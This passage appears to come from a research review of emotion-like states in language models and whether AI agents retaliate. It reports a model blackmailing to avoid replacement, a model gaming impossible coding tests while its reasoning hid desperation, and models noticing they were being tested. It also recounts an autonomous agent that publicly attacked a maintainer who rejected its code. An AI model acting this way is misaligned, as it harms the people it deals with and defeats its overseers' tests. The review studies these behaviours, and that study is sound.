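Another obstacle to a model benefiting from such a temper is that its developer is best placed to discover it and can remove it instead of giving in to it. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an earlier model, Opus 4, blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic attributes the behaviour largely to pretraining. Its safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which did little to discourage blackmail when a model was acting as an agent with tools. Training a model on examples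 in which it resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced it to 3%.

The zero scores may overstate the change. Both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during these scenarios that they were being tested, according to Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the models would do in a real emergency. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

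### Desperation without visible signs

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that Claude couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists in general. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, steering towards desperation increased cheating and steering towards calm reduced it.

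When the researchers reduced calm, the model's text was full of outbursts in capital letters and included questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased desperation, cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

Asking a model about its emotional state may not reveal it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered several open models towards a state of pain and asked them whether anything had changed. In 94% of its reports, a Llama model said that nothing had, and two Qwen models said the same in 78% and 100% of theirs. The models' writing still sometimes showed signs of pain. Unsteered models judged answers written under the same steering as if someone else had written them, and detected pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on the model.

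Hidden desperation is a problem for anyone relying on a model's work, but it doesn't make the model's threats any stronger, because cheating on a test doesn't punish anyone. In a negotiation, a desperate agent might make a threat or accept a terrible offer, and neither experiment tested which it would do.

### Could a model hold a grudge?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity in Claude comparable to the anger a person may feel for days after an insult. The emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving character, the vectors represent the character's grief and may go back to representing the assistant's own reactions when the story ends.

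But the model can still use earlier text. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described plans for an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Activity in the later layers still differed between the versions while the model processed the party plans, and the "happy" vector was much more active just before the reply to the happier user. A past insult could affect a later decision in the same way if it is still in the model's context when the decision is made.

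This may be enough for deterrence, because a threat to retaliate requires its maker to be angry only when someone does what the threat was meant to prevent. The tendency to react that way would lie in the model's weights, which don't change from one conversation to the next. A model shown the same record of an insult next year would react just as it does now, whereas a person would probably have calmed down.

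Zare sets a higher standard for resentment, requiring an agent to carry a remembered injury as part of its own history. An external log that the model can look up doesn't qualify. The injury must have a lasting effect on the agent's expectations and commitments, without anyone supplying the text again. Current models mostly fall short of this standard. But this should matter little to an opponent if a record of the offence reliably leads the agent to retaliate.

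The practical weakness is that the agent doesn't control the record of its past dealings. Suppose a supplier cheats a company's purchasing agent and then opens a new conversation. Unless the company has stored what happened and the software retrieves it, the agent will treat the supplier as a stranger. It will do the same if it receives a summary that omits the cheating. Zare also cites work by Kovač and colleagues showing that the values language models express become less stable as conversations get longer. A standing threat based on these states is therefore only as dependable as the model's memory system and instructions.

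### Do these states work as emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found functional emotions, meaning behaviour like that of a person in an emotional state, driven by an internal representation of that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, accept that consciousness can be left aside but think the label still claims too much. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations and reorganising how the mind works in response, and that Claude's representations only partly perform the first and show little sign of the second.

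Goldenberg and Gross base their objection about interpretation on brain research. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and a review of hundreds of imaging studies found no consistent brain pattern for each emotion. They therefore think a single, stable "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of what the word means than like fear. One reply is that the method had to produce a single vector because it averaged 1,200 stories for each emotion. The average shows what those stories have in common, but can't show that they were all alike. The vector's activation also depends on the situation, as the Tylenol test showed. Differences between people should also be compared with differences between models or characters, because all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training.

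The other objection is harder to answer. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. But a language model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, so Goldenberg and Gross conclude that its emotion vectors only influence the output, as any other feature of the text would.

The fixed sequence leaves more room for reorganisation than this suggests. The weight a model gives each earlier word depends on its current activity, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its attention. A model that reasons in text can also take more or fewer steps before it decides. Two studies found some signs of such changes. Williams describes a 2026 experiment in which Han and colleagues (a different Han from the one who simulated guilt) trained a small model to find its way through a maze, extracted a vector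 associated with bad outcomes, and added it while the model did other tasks. The model then got caught in loops of self-doubt, became less confident in its answers and refused more requests. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), anger made some models explore fewer options early on and made another take longer to settle on a choice, but it had no reliable effect on the quality of their decisions.

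This still falls well short of the lasting change across several kinds of processing that Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Williams makes the same point. In people and animals, bad moods draw attention to threats, bring back unhappy memories, make ambiguous signs look worse and increase sensitivity to losses. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews, including Anthropic's, tested for any of these effects.

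Williams also doubts that the emotions belong to the model. Claude uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of its own character, the user and people in stories, so the vectors might be beliefs about how a character feels, which the model then acts out. But the same representations could serve both purposes, as probably happens to some extent in people. And a model that exposes someone's affair while acting out anger does the same damage as one that is angry. Williams agrees that acted emotions can be dangerous but points out that the two readings lead to different predictions. If the temper belongs to a character, changing the character should change the temper. That would matter a great deal for threats, because a company could then make a vengeful negotiator forgiving by rewriting a line of its instructions.

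For the cause test, the experiments matter more than the label. In the blackmail scenario, the threat of replacement activated the "desperate" vector, and adding more of that vector increased blackmail. This is good evidence of a causal role in one model and one kind of scenario, but it doesn't show how much of the original 22% blackmail rate depended on desperation. Williams mentions a warning from Gilg and colleagues, who found that adding a direction in another model changed its choices between tasks, but removing it barely changed the model's ordinary choices.

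### Steering emotion in small models

If emotion vectors work like human emotions, steering a model towards anger should change its choices much as anger changes a person's. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, using 23 small models and seven classic games, including the ultimatum game. They set the games in realistic situations drawn from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from people's jobs. They took the vectors from the models' activity on short descriptions of events that had made people feel anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise.

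The first measure was how far steering moved a model's choices in any direction, as a share of the possible range. The second was the net movement in the direction that research on people would predict. If half the choices in a yes-or-no game changed, but equally often each way, the first measure would be 0.5 and the second would be 0.

When Llama-3.2-3B reasoned step by step before choosing, steering moved its choices by 28% of the range on average, but the net movement in the human direction was only 7%. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 25% and zero. In the escalation game, where bidders who drop out still lose what they have bid, some models' choices moved very slightly in the direction opposite to the human one.

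The researchers also steered the models with random vectors. With step-by-step reasoning, these moved the choices of all 23 models slightly more than the emotion vectors did, but with almost no net movement in the human direction. The size of the changes therefore shows that small models' choices are easy to disturb, but it isn't evidence about emotion. Step-by-step reasoning increased the movement in 18 of the 23 models, perhaps because an early disturbance influenced everything that followed.

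These results suggest that emotion steering doesn't reliably give an agent a human temper. They are weaker evidence about larger models, partly because the vectors may have been poor. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared two ways of finding emotion vectors. In all seven comparisons, vectors from stories that a model wrote itself separated the emotions better than vectors from passages it only read. Lin and colleagues used text that the models only read. Even with the better method, happy and sad pointed partly the same way in every small model that Jeong examined, whereas joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions in Claude. Steering nevertheless changed the tone of the text as intended in 37 of 40 cases, according to a separate emotion classifier. Steering therefore makes a small model sound angry much more reliably than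 it makes the model choose as an angry person would.

The main exception was the responder's decision in the ultimatum game, where steering moved choices in the direction seen in humans in 20 of the 23 models when they reasoned step by step and in all 23 when they didn't. The effect was close to zero in several models but reached 38% of the range in InternVL3-1B. The score combines all six emotions, so a model that accepts more offers when steered towards happiness raises the score as much as one that rejects more when steered towards anger.

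## Whether language models punish unfairness at their own cost

Steering shows what a model does when researchers supply the emotion. A model with its own retaliatory disposition would punish an unfair offer or a betrayal without steering, and would give something up to do it. Researchers have tested for this with the games they use on people, and many models do punish. Why they punish is much harder to establish, partly because the models are playing for imaginary points.

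### Outraged bystanders

The largest experiment, *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people. In the game, two players have earned 30 points together and one of them decides the split. A third player, who has lost nothing, observes the split and has 10 points. This observer can let the split stand or pay to wipe out everything the splitter earned. The 60 rounds combined six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, with ten prices for punishing, from 0 to 9 points. Every round had new players, so an observer who punished couldn't expect better treatment later.

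The agents ran on four models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Each agent also received a persona, a description that matched the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more than people did. In a situation where people would punish half the time, the estimates imply that o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 98%.

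People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as they had to give up more to punish. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high up to 20:10. At 16:14, the splitter has taken one point more than an even share, and the punisher destroys all 16 of the splitter's points. The models also responded less than people did to how much they had to give up. GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more.

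This all-or-nothing pattern would discourage unfair splits but would not limit how unfair they are. Suppose observers punish every unfair split 90% of the time. A splitter can then expect 15 points from an even split, 1.6 from 16:14 and 2 from 20:10. Anyone who knows this and cares about points will split evenly, but someone who is going to be unfair anyway does best by taking as much as possible. People punish more unfair splits more, which gives that person a reason to take less.

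### Does the emotion do any work?

Before choosing, people and models rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, from −100 to 100. After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. The ratings were more closely linked to punishment in three of the four models than in people. With the price of punishing held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5, the exception among the models.

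The reasoning models responded more to the price than the other two models did, which made them more like people. They also relied most on reported emotion. Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each group's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. The pleasantness rating contributed most for both reasoning models, at just over 40%. For people, the fairness of the split contributed 34%, the price 31% and pleasantness 21%.

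An emotion rating can predict a choice without causing it, so Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the questions about emotion. Compared with that version, asking about emotion roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and for o3-mini, and raised them more than fivefold for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that an unfair split probably leads to an emotion-like state, which then affects the decision.

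The experiment shows that writing down an emotion makes these models punish more, but it doesn't show that they had the emotion before anyone asked. People who solved a simple sum on the same grid instead of rating their emotions didn't punish more, so in people the effect comes from thinking about emotion and not from answering an extra question. The paper reports no such control for the models. A question about feelings also suggests to a model that it is in a scene about outrage. Once the model has written that it feels terrible, the rating is part of the text it is continuing, and punishment is the natural next step. The experiments with pain steering also found that models' reports about their own states are unreliable.

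The part of the effect of unfairness that ran through emotion weakened in people as the price of punishment rose, but tripled in o3-mini between low and high prices. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to let cost restrain emotion. The increase may also be partly arithmetic, because a model that punishes nearly every unfair split when punishment is cheap leaves almost no choices for emotion to change until the price is high.

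### What models will accept for themselves

The observer in this game is defending a stranger, but a threat usually depends on how an agent reacts when it is wronged itself. An agent may react differently in the two cases, as Claude seemed to when it responded to exploitation and to criticism. The ultimatum game tests the second, more relevant case.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the game without personas. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the opponent was a person or another AI, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a person. The models chose a split when proposing and named the lowest share they would accept when responding. The table gives averages across all conditions.

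| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in how language models split money. In "Spock mode", a model offers little and accepts almost anything, as a player who cared only about money would. In "human mode", it favours fair splits and turns down low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. The same model can switch between modes. Llama 3.3, for example, offered more than 90% of the money when playing for itself against another AI, but advised people to offer far less.

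As responders in the ultimatum game, most of the models were closer to pure payoff maximizers, who accept any positive offer, than to people, who tend to refuse offers below 20%. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, while Mistral would accept only offers of nearly half or more.

Some models behaved strangely in ways the averages don't show. The small Llama model insisted on at least half in most conditions, but when it played for itself against another AI, its minimum was about 23% of $10 and almost nothing of the larger sums. In the same condition, the large Llama model's minimum rose from about 2% of $10 to about half of $10,000, so it was most willing to refuse when refusing would cost it thousands of dollars. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma, the minimum fell as the sum grew, as one would expect of a player who dislikes unfairness but also wants the money.

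The models stated these minimums without receiving an actual offer. A person who vows to refuse anything under $5 may still take $3 when offered it, and the same could be true of a model. When the model was advising someone, the prompt also asked what the person "should" accept. That wording invites advice about fairness or strategy, so the answers reveal little about how the model itself would react to an insulting offer.

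### Generous proposers and larger stakes

When explaining their generous offers, the models often described rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving an AI opponent $9 to make sure the opponent accepted. If these explanations are accurate, such models are very easy to deter, because they will give up most of the money just to avoid a possible refusal.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide money in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, and in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept it. A proposer who is generous only to avoid refusal should give less in the dictator game. Five models did, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The clearest case was DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing in the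 dictator game. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. The risk of refusal can't explain their generosity, so an opponent would gain nothing by threatening to refuse.

Polachek and colleagues used the stakes from an experiment in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. People there became less likely to reject low offers as the sum grew, and proposers offered a smaller share. Only one of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, steadily lowered its offers as the sum rose. The study didn't test models as responders, so it can't show whether they also become more willing to accept low offers when the stakes are high.

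### Sad and disgusted responders

An older line of work told models which emotion to feel. In *EAI* (2024), Mozikov, Severin and colleagues put one of five emotions, such as anger or fear, into a model's instructions before it played. The emotion changed the models' choices, though often not in the way it changes people's. How closely the models matched people also depended on the language of the instructions. GPT-3.5 was fairly human-like in English and much less so in Russian. Such experiments test whether a model can play as an angry person would, so they provide little evidence about whether an unfair offer makes the model angry.

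*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of prompting with steering in several open models. As responders, the models saw every unfair whole-dollar offer from pots of $5 to $15. Sad and disgusted people reject more unfair offers than people in a neutral mood. Most of the models did too when the researchers induced those emotions. The main exception was an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3.

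A prompted model reasoned calmly about the emotion and used it as a premise. In one illustration, a model works out that a gamble is the better choice but avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. When a model was steered, its reasoning itself sounded frightened or sad. Prompting tended to produce extreme changes, whereas steering produced smaller, less reliable ones that were often more like those seen in people. In other decision tasks, steering only the reasoning, not the final answer, usually changed choices about as much as steering everything. Much of an emotion's influence in these models therefore seems to pass through the written reasoning.

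Both methods induce an emotion unrelated to the offer. They show that inducing sadness makes a model refuse more often, but a neutral model could still refuse a bad offer for a reason other than emotion.

### Grudges in repeated games

In a repeated game, a model can punish a specific opponent for what that opponent did. In the best-known result, from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 was unforgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Mozikov and colleagues' summary, it defected in every later round after the other player defected once.

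GPT-4's refusal to forgive a defection looks like a grudge, but whether it lowers the model's score depends on the opponent. Suppose two players get 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If the opponent defects once by mistake and then cooperates for ten rounds, a model that never forgives scores 50 over those rounds, and one that forgives scores 30. If the opponent plays tit for tat instead, the unforgiving model scores only 14. GPT-4's behaviour therefore hurts its score only if the opponent retaliates. Against an opponent who doesn't, a player seeking points and a player acting from resentment would both defect, so those matches can't distinguish the two motives.

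Newer models don't all behave like this. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the same game and found lasting differences between companies' models. Google's Gemini models punished defectors and exploited cooperators. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation after a betrayal. But GPT-4 behaved differently from OpenAI's later models, which suggests that an opponent can't predict retaliation from the company alone.

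Language models also sometimes fail to retaliate where people would. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), groups of four Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put some in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to each player for every token put in. Players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. People who are punished in this game sometimes strike back in the next round. In the Qwen models, the correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt out in the next round was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.12.

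Three of the six model sizes mostly punished the players who had contributed most, often from the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. The largest model tended to punish low contributors. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it slightly lowered those of all the Qwen models. These models therefore paid to punish without gaining the cooperation that a disposition to retaliate can bring.

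Punishment in Teo's game was anonymous, so a punished model couldn't target whoever had punished it, and the test could only have detected a general rise in punishing. The program that read the models' answers also counted unreadable ones as zero punishment. The Qwen models are small and dated, and they may differ in other ways from the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Still, the two results together are a reason not to treat the tendency to punish as a single trait, since a model can punish heavily as a bystander yet not react to being punished itself.

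A model's statements about forgiveness are also a poor predictor of its choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a Qwen model towards forgiveness and had another model rate how forgiving its answers sounded. The ratings rose, but its choices became less forgiving in a game about trusting someone who had already betrayed it and in a game with costly punishment. After the betrayal, for instance, it wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 out of $100.

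### Imitation, wording or a rule

A model may refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game because the text it learned from contains many descriptions of the game, in which people usually refuse such offers. Tak and colleagues raise this possibility, since the effects of sadness and disgust on the game are well documented. The same tendency might also explain why the responder's decision was the main exception in Lin and colleagues' steering experiments.

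Copying published results can't be the whole explanation. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, and this "endowment effect" is about as famous as the ultimatum game. Yet every model that Tak and colleagues tested did the reverse when no emotion was induced, so fame alone doesn't make a model reproduce a human result. Araujo and Uhlig also doubt that models simply repeat published answers, because the models' explanations didn't read that way. This is weak evidence, since they also warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its choice.

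A better test would change the rules so that the familiar answer no longer makes sense. The impunity game does this, and an experimenter could go further by paying the proposer a bonus for each refusal. The refusals would then stop if the model was using them to punish, but continue if it was repeating the usual result.

Another problem is the lack of real stakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that models punish so readily because they have nothing to lose. But the people in their experiment had very little to lose either. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so giving up all 10 would have cost a tenth of a yuan, and people still punished less as the price rose. A model seems to need something other than money at risk. An experimenter could give an agent a limited budget for a task, let it spend part of that budget on punishing a cheat, and see whether it still punishes when doing so means failing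 the task. Failing would be closer to a real loss than giving up points, because training has given the agent some tendency to finish its work.

Wording also affects the results, sometimes greatly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, agents without personas behaved less like people, so some of the apparent outrage may come from persona descriptions that included the person's sensitivity to injustice. Polachek and colleagues found that adding a sentence that asked the model to respond as a human would raised most models' offers, and that mentioning some existing wealth lowered nearly all of them. But Teo called the same costly sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and found that the harsher word had no consistent effect. Researchers can repeat a game in many wordings and without a persona, and trust only the results that hold across all these versions, but an opponent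 can't do that if the agent's instructions are private.

A fairness rule best fits the *Outraged AI* results. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned that unfairness deserves punishment, and apply this rule with little regard for how unfair a split is or how much punishing costs. Anger ought to grow with the offence, so one would expect it to bring much more punishment for a 20:10 split than for 16:14, whereas a rule against unequal splits would treat the two alike. Such a rule could also produce both the bad mood in the ratings and the punishment, so the two would be correlated even if the mood had no effect on punishment.

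Changing who is responsible for the split would help to distinguish anger from a simple rule against inequality. If dice produce a 20:10 split, nobody has behaved badly, so an observer has no one to be angry at, but the rule still applies. However, a model could pass this test without anything like anger if it had learned a subtler rule based partly on intentions.

Researchers could avoid that difficulty by looking inside the model. They could measure whether an unfair offer activates the model's "angry" vector, subtract it at that moment, and see whether the model now accepts. They would also have to check that the model still recognizes the offer as unfair, and that subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size doesn't have the same effect. If refusals fell only when anger was removed, the model would pass the cause test. The experiments above instead added emotions from outside or asked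 about them, and neither method isolates the reaction the offer itself provokes.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Experiments like these don't show whether agents retaliate in ordinary use, but in one well-documented case from February 2026, an agent appears to have done so. On 10 February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. According to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, tests suggested a speed gain of about 36%, but Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project reserves some easy tasks for human newcomers.

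The agent replied that reviewers should "judge the code, not the coder", and linked to a post on its own website titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent blamed the refusal on ego and fear of competition in the post. The post later disappeared, and the agent apologized publicly, admitting it had "crossed a line". It kept submitting code to other projects.

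It was unclear at first how much of this the agent did by itself. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* carried a press report saying that the agent's owner might have written the post or asked for it. There was reason to suspect this, since the agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for such agents, contained a lot of obviously human activity posing as AI.

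The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he apologised to Shambaugh and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. He said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. This account comes from an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying responsibility, and he did set the agent up and leave it unsupervised. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, which the owner can write and the agent can edit. Shambaugh suspected that one of them had put the preoccupation with open source there.

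If the owner's account is true, the case passes the trigger test, since a refusal set off the attack. It is less clear whether it passes the cost test. The post took the agent almost no effort to write, but it damaged the agent's chances of getting code into matplotlib, where, according to Shambaugh, a personal attack would normally lead to a ban. His own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. On that reading, the post was a badly judged attempt at compellence rather than revenge taken at the agent's own expense.

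The cause of the post cannot be determined. The owner switched between several companies' models, so identifying which one wrote it would require his records, and nobody measured the model's internal activity. A model with an active representation of anger could have written the post, but so could one that had read thousands of online quarrels between programmers and their reviewers and wrote what usually comes next.

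The agent gave no warning before it published its post, so fear of the post can't have influenced Shambaugh's original decision. Fear of a similar post could influence the next maintainer, who now knows that refusing an agent's code may bring a public attack. That maintainer might accept the code to avoid an attack, or might refuse all code from agents, including those that have never attacked anyone.

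## How displayed emotion affects bargaining and trust among AI agents

Displayed anger can strengthen a threat only if the other side backs down in response. People often do, as when Reed's proposers offered more to an actress who looked angry. A language model might not respond to the display, or might treat it as evidence of what its opponent will do next. In the most direct test so far, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners whose faces showed emotion. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* compares the results with those of people who played the same game in an earlier study.

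### Twenty rounds with an expressive partner

The game lasted 20 rounds. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if both defected, each got 3. A lone defector got 7 and the other player got 2. The partner was a script, though the instructions described it as a participant from an online pool.

The researchers varied the partner's conduct, reputation and facial expression. A "generous" partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, while an "extortionist" exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to keep it cooperating. Before the game, the model read that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. After each round, the model saw the partner's expression in a picture without a caption.

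Partners with "cooperative" faces looked happy after both players cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model. Partners with "competitive" faces looked happy after exploiting the model and regretful after both cooperated, as if they had missed a chance. Other partners always looked neutral. Both expressive kinds looked angry when the model exploited them, so comparing them tests the effect of joy and regret, but not whether anger alone deters anyone.

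The table shows how strongly each factor influenced cooperation, measured by partial eta squared. This runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors. Models vary less from game to game than people do, which raises their values, so it is safer to compare values within a row than between people and models.

| Player | Partner's conduct | Reputation | Facial expression |
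|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

People based their choices mainly on what their partner did, and faces influenced them about as much as reputation. The three older models also responded to faces. When these models and the human players were analyzed together, the cooperation rate was 54.6% with cooperative faces and 43.6% with competitive ones.

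Partners' facial expressions had no reliable overall effect on the choices of the three newer models, which are reasoning models. These models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionists. They cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5% with those who had a bad one. Only Gemini 3's cooperation varied reliably with the partner's expression.

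The change between generations is smaller than it appears. Claude hardly responded to faces in either version, and much of the older models' response came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also ran each older model 39 times per condition but each newer one only 10 times, which made a small effect harder to detect in the newer models.

### Noticing an emotion without acting on it

Before each round, the researchers asked the models how likely the partner was to cooperate. The partner's facial expressions influenced the newer models' answers at least as much as the older models' (0.102 against 0.083 on the same measure). The older models' choices closely followed their answers, while the newer models' choices depended more on what the partner had done.

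One of Claude 4.6's explanations shows how this could happen. A partner with a good reputation had exploited Claude and then looked regretful. Claude called the expression encouraging but defected anyway, because otherwise the partner might think it could keep defecting without consequence.

Anger may have had more effect in another case. Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 had each defected against a partner who cooperated, and the partner looked angry. Both models switched to cooperation, writing that they expected retaliation and hoped to repair the relationship, which is how a victim's anger is supposed to work. But GPT-5.2 also switched in this situation and explained the change only in terms of points, so the anger may not have been necessary. Such explanations are also unreliable.

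De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models rely on a partner's displayed emotion when better evidence is missing or contradictory. A partner's face adds little if reputation and conduct already agree. It might matter more if, for example, a partner with a bad reputation behaves generously. GPT-5.2's play gives some support to this idea. With generous partners of unknown reputation, it usually fitted a rule of always cooperating, but when those partners showed competitive faces, it fitted the unforgiving grim trigger strategy better.

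The evidence for this idea is uneven, though. When a face contradicted both reputation and conduct, the newer models generally ignored it. The clearest signs of a conditional effect come from Gemini 3. The researchers proposed the idea to explain their results and haven't yet tested it on new data.

Ignoring the faces was also the right choice in this game. The partner's moves were scripted, and the researchers paired every kind of face with every kind of conduct, so the expressions didn't help predict the next move. In a real dispute, an angry opponent may well be more likely to retaliate, and a model that ignored the anger could make a serious mistake.

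It is also unclear whether reasoning caused the difference between the generations. The newer models had different training data and safety training. They also had to explain every choice, which the older models didn't have to do in the main experiment, and explaining choices can change behaviour.

In a second game, the "harmony game", cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, because they kept reacting to the partner's reputation, conduct and face when none of these mattered. The newer models always cooperated, except for one defection when their reasoning was set to the minimum. So their better play doesn't depend entirely on long reasoning, and some of the older models' sensitivity to emotion may have come from misinterpreting the game.

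Six open-weight models gave weaker results. Facial expressions reliably affected only Google's Gemma 4, mostly when the partner's reputation was unknown. The other models may have been bad at recognising the expressions.

### Whom to trust in the last round

Defecting in the last round brings 2 extra points and no later punishment. An agent that still cooperates gives up that gain, much as an honest trustee does. The table shows how often each player cooperated in the last round with a generous partner, averaged over the three reputations.

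| Partner's faces | People | Claude 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 64% | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| Neutral | 43% | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| Competitive | 48% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of these games and GPT-5.2 in none. GPT-5.2 often predicted that its partner would cooperate and defected anyway, so self-protection alone doesn't explain its choices. Claude's cooperation didn't depend on the partner's reputation or expression, so a fixed rule of repaying generosity explains it at least as well as anything resembling guilt. The newer models generally defected against extortionists in the last round.

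Gemini 3 is the only newer model here whose trustworthiness depended on its partner's displayed emotion. With partners of unknown reputation, it cooperated in 8 of 10 games when their faces were cooperative, all 10 when they were neutral and only 2 when they were competitive. With partners of bad reputation, the figures were 5, 4 and 0. Compared with neutral faces, competitive ones reduced its cooperation, while cooperative ones raised it little or not at all. People, by contrast, cooperated more when faces were cooperative than when they were neutral, and no less when they were competitive.

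An opponent who knows which model it faces could exploit each of these habits. Against Claude 4.6, it could behave generously for 19 rounds and defect in the last, when Claude can no longer respond. The opponent would earn 7 points in that round instead of 5, and Claude would get 2. Claude's reliability still helps an honest partner, who can cooperate to the end without fear of defection. If copies of each model treated one another as they treated the generous script, two copies of Claude would get 5 points each in the last round, and two copies of GPT-5.2 would get 3 each.

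GPT-5.2 is easy to predict, so its partner should defect in the last round too and get 3 points instead of 2. But cooperation could then unravel backwards from the last round, as in the chain-store paradox. A partner can reduce this risk by keeping the end date uncertain or by structuring the deal so that GPT-5.2 never makes the last move unsupervised.

A partner that plans to betray Gemini 3 can gain by showing it cooperative faces, which takes no effort. Suppose the partner's reputation is unknown and it has been generous so far. By these figures, if it defects in the last round, it can expect 6.2 points after showing cooperative faces and 3.8 after showing competitive ones.

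### Warm and dominant negotiators

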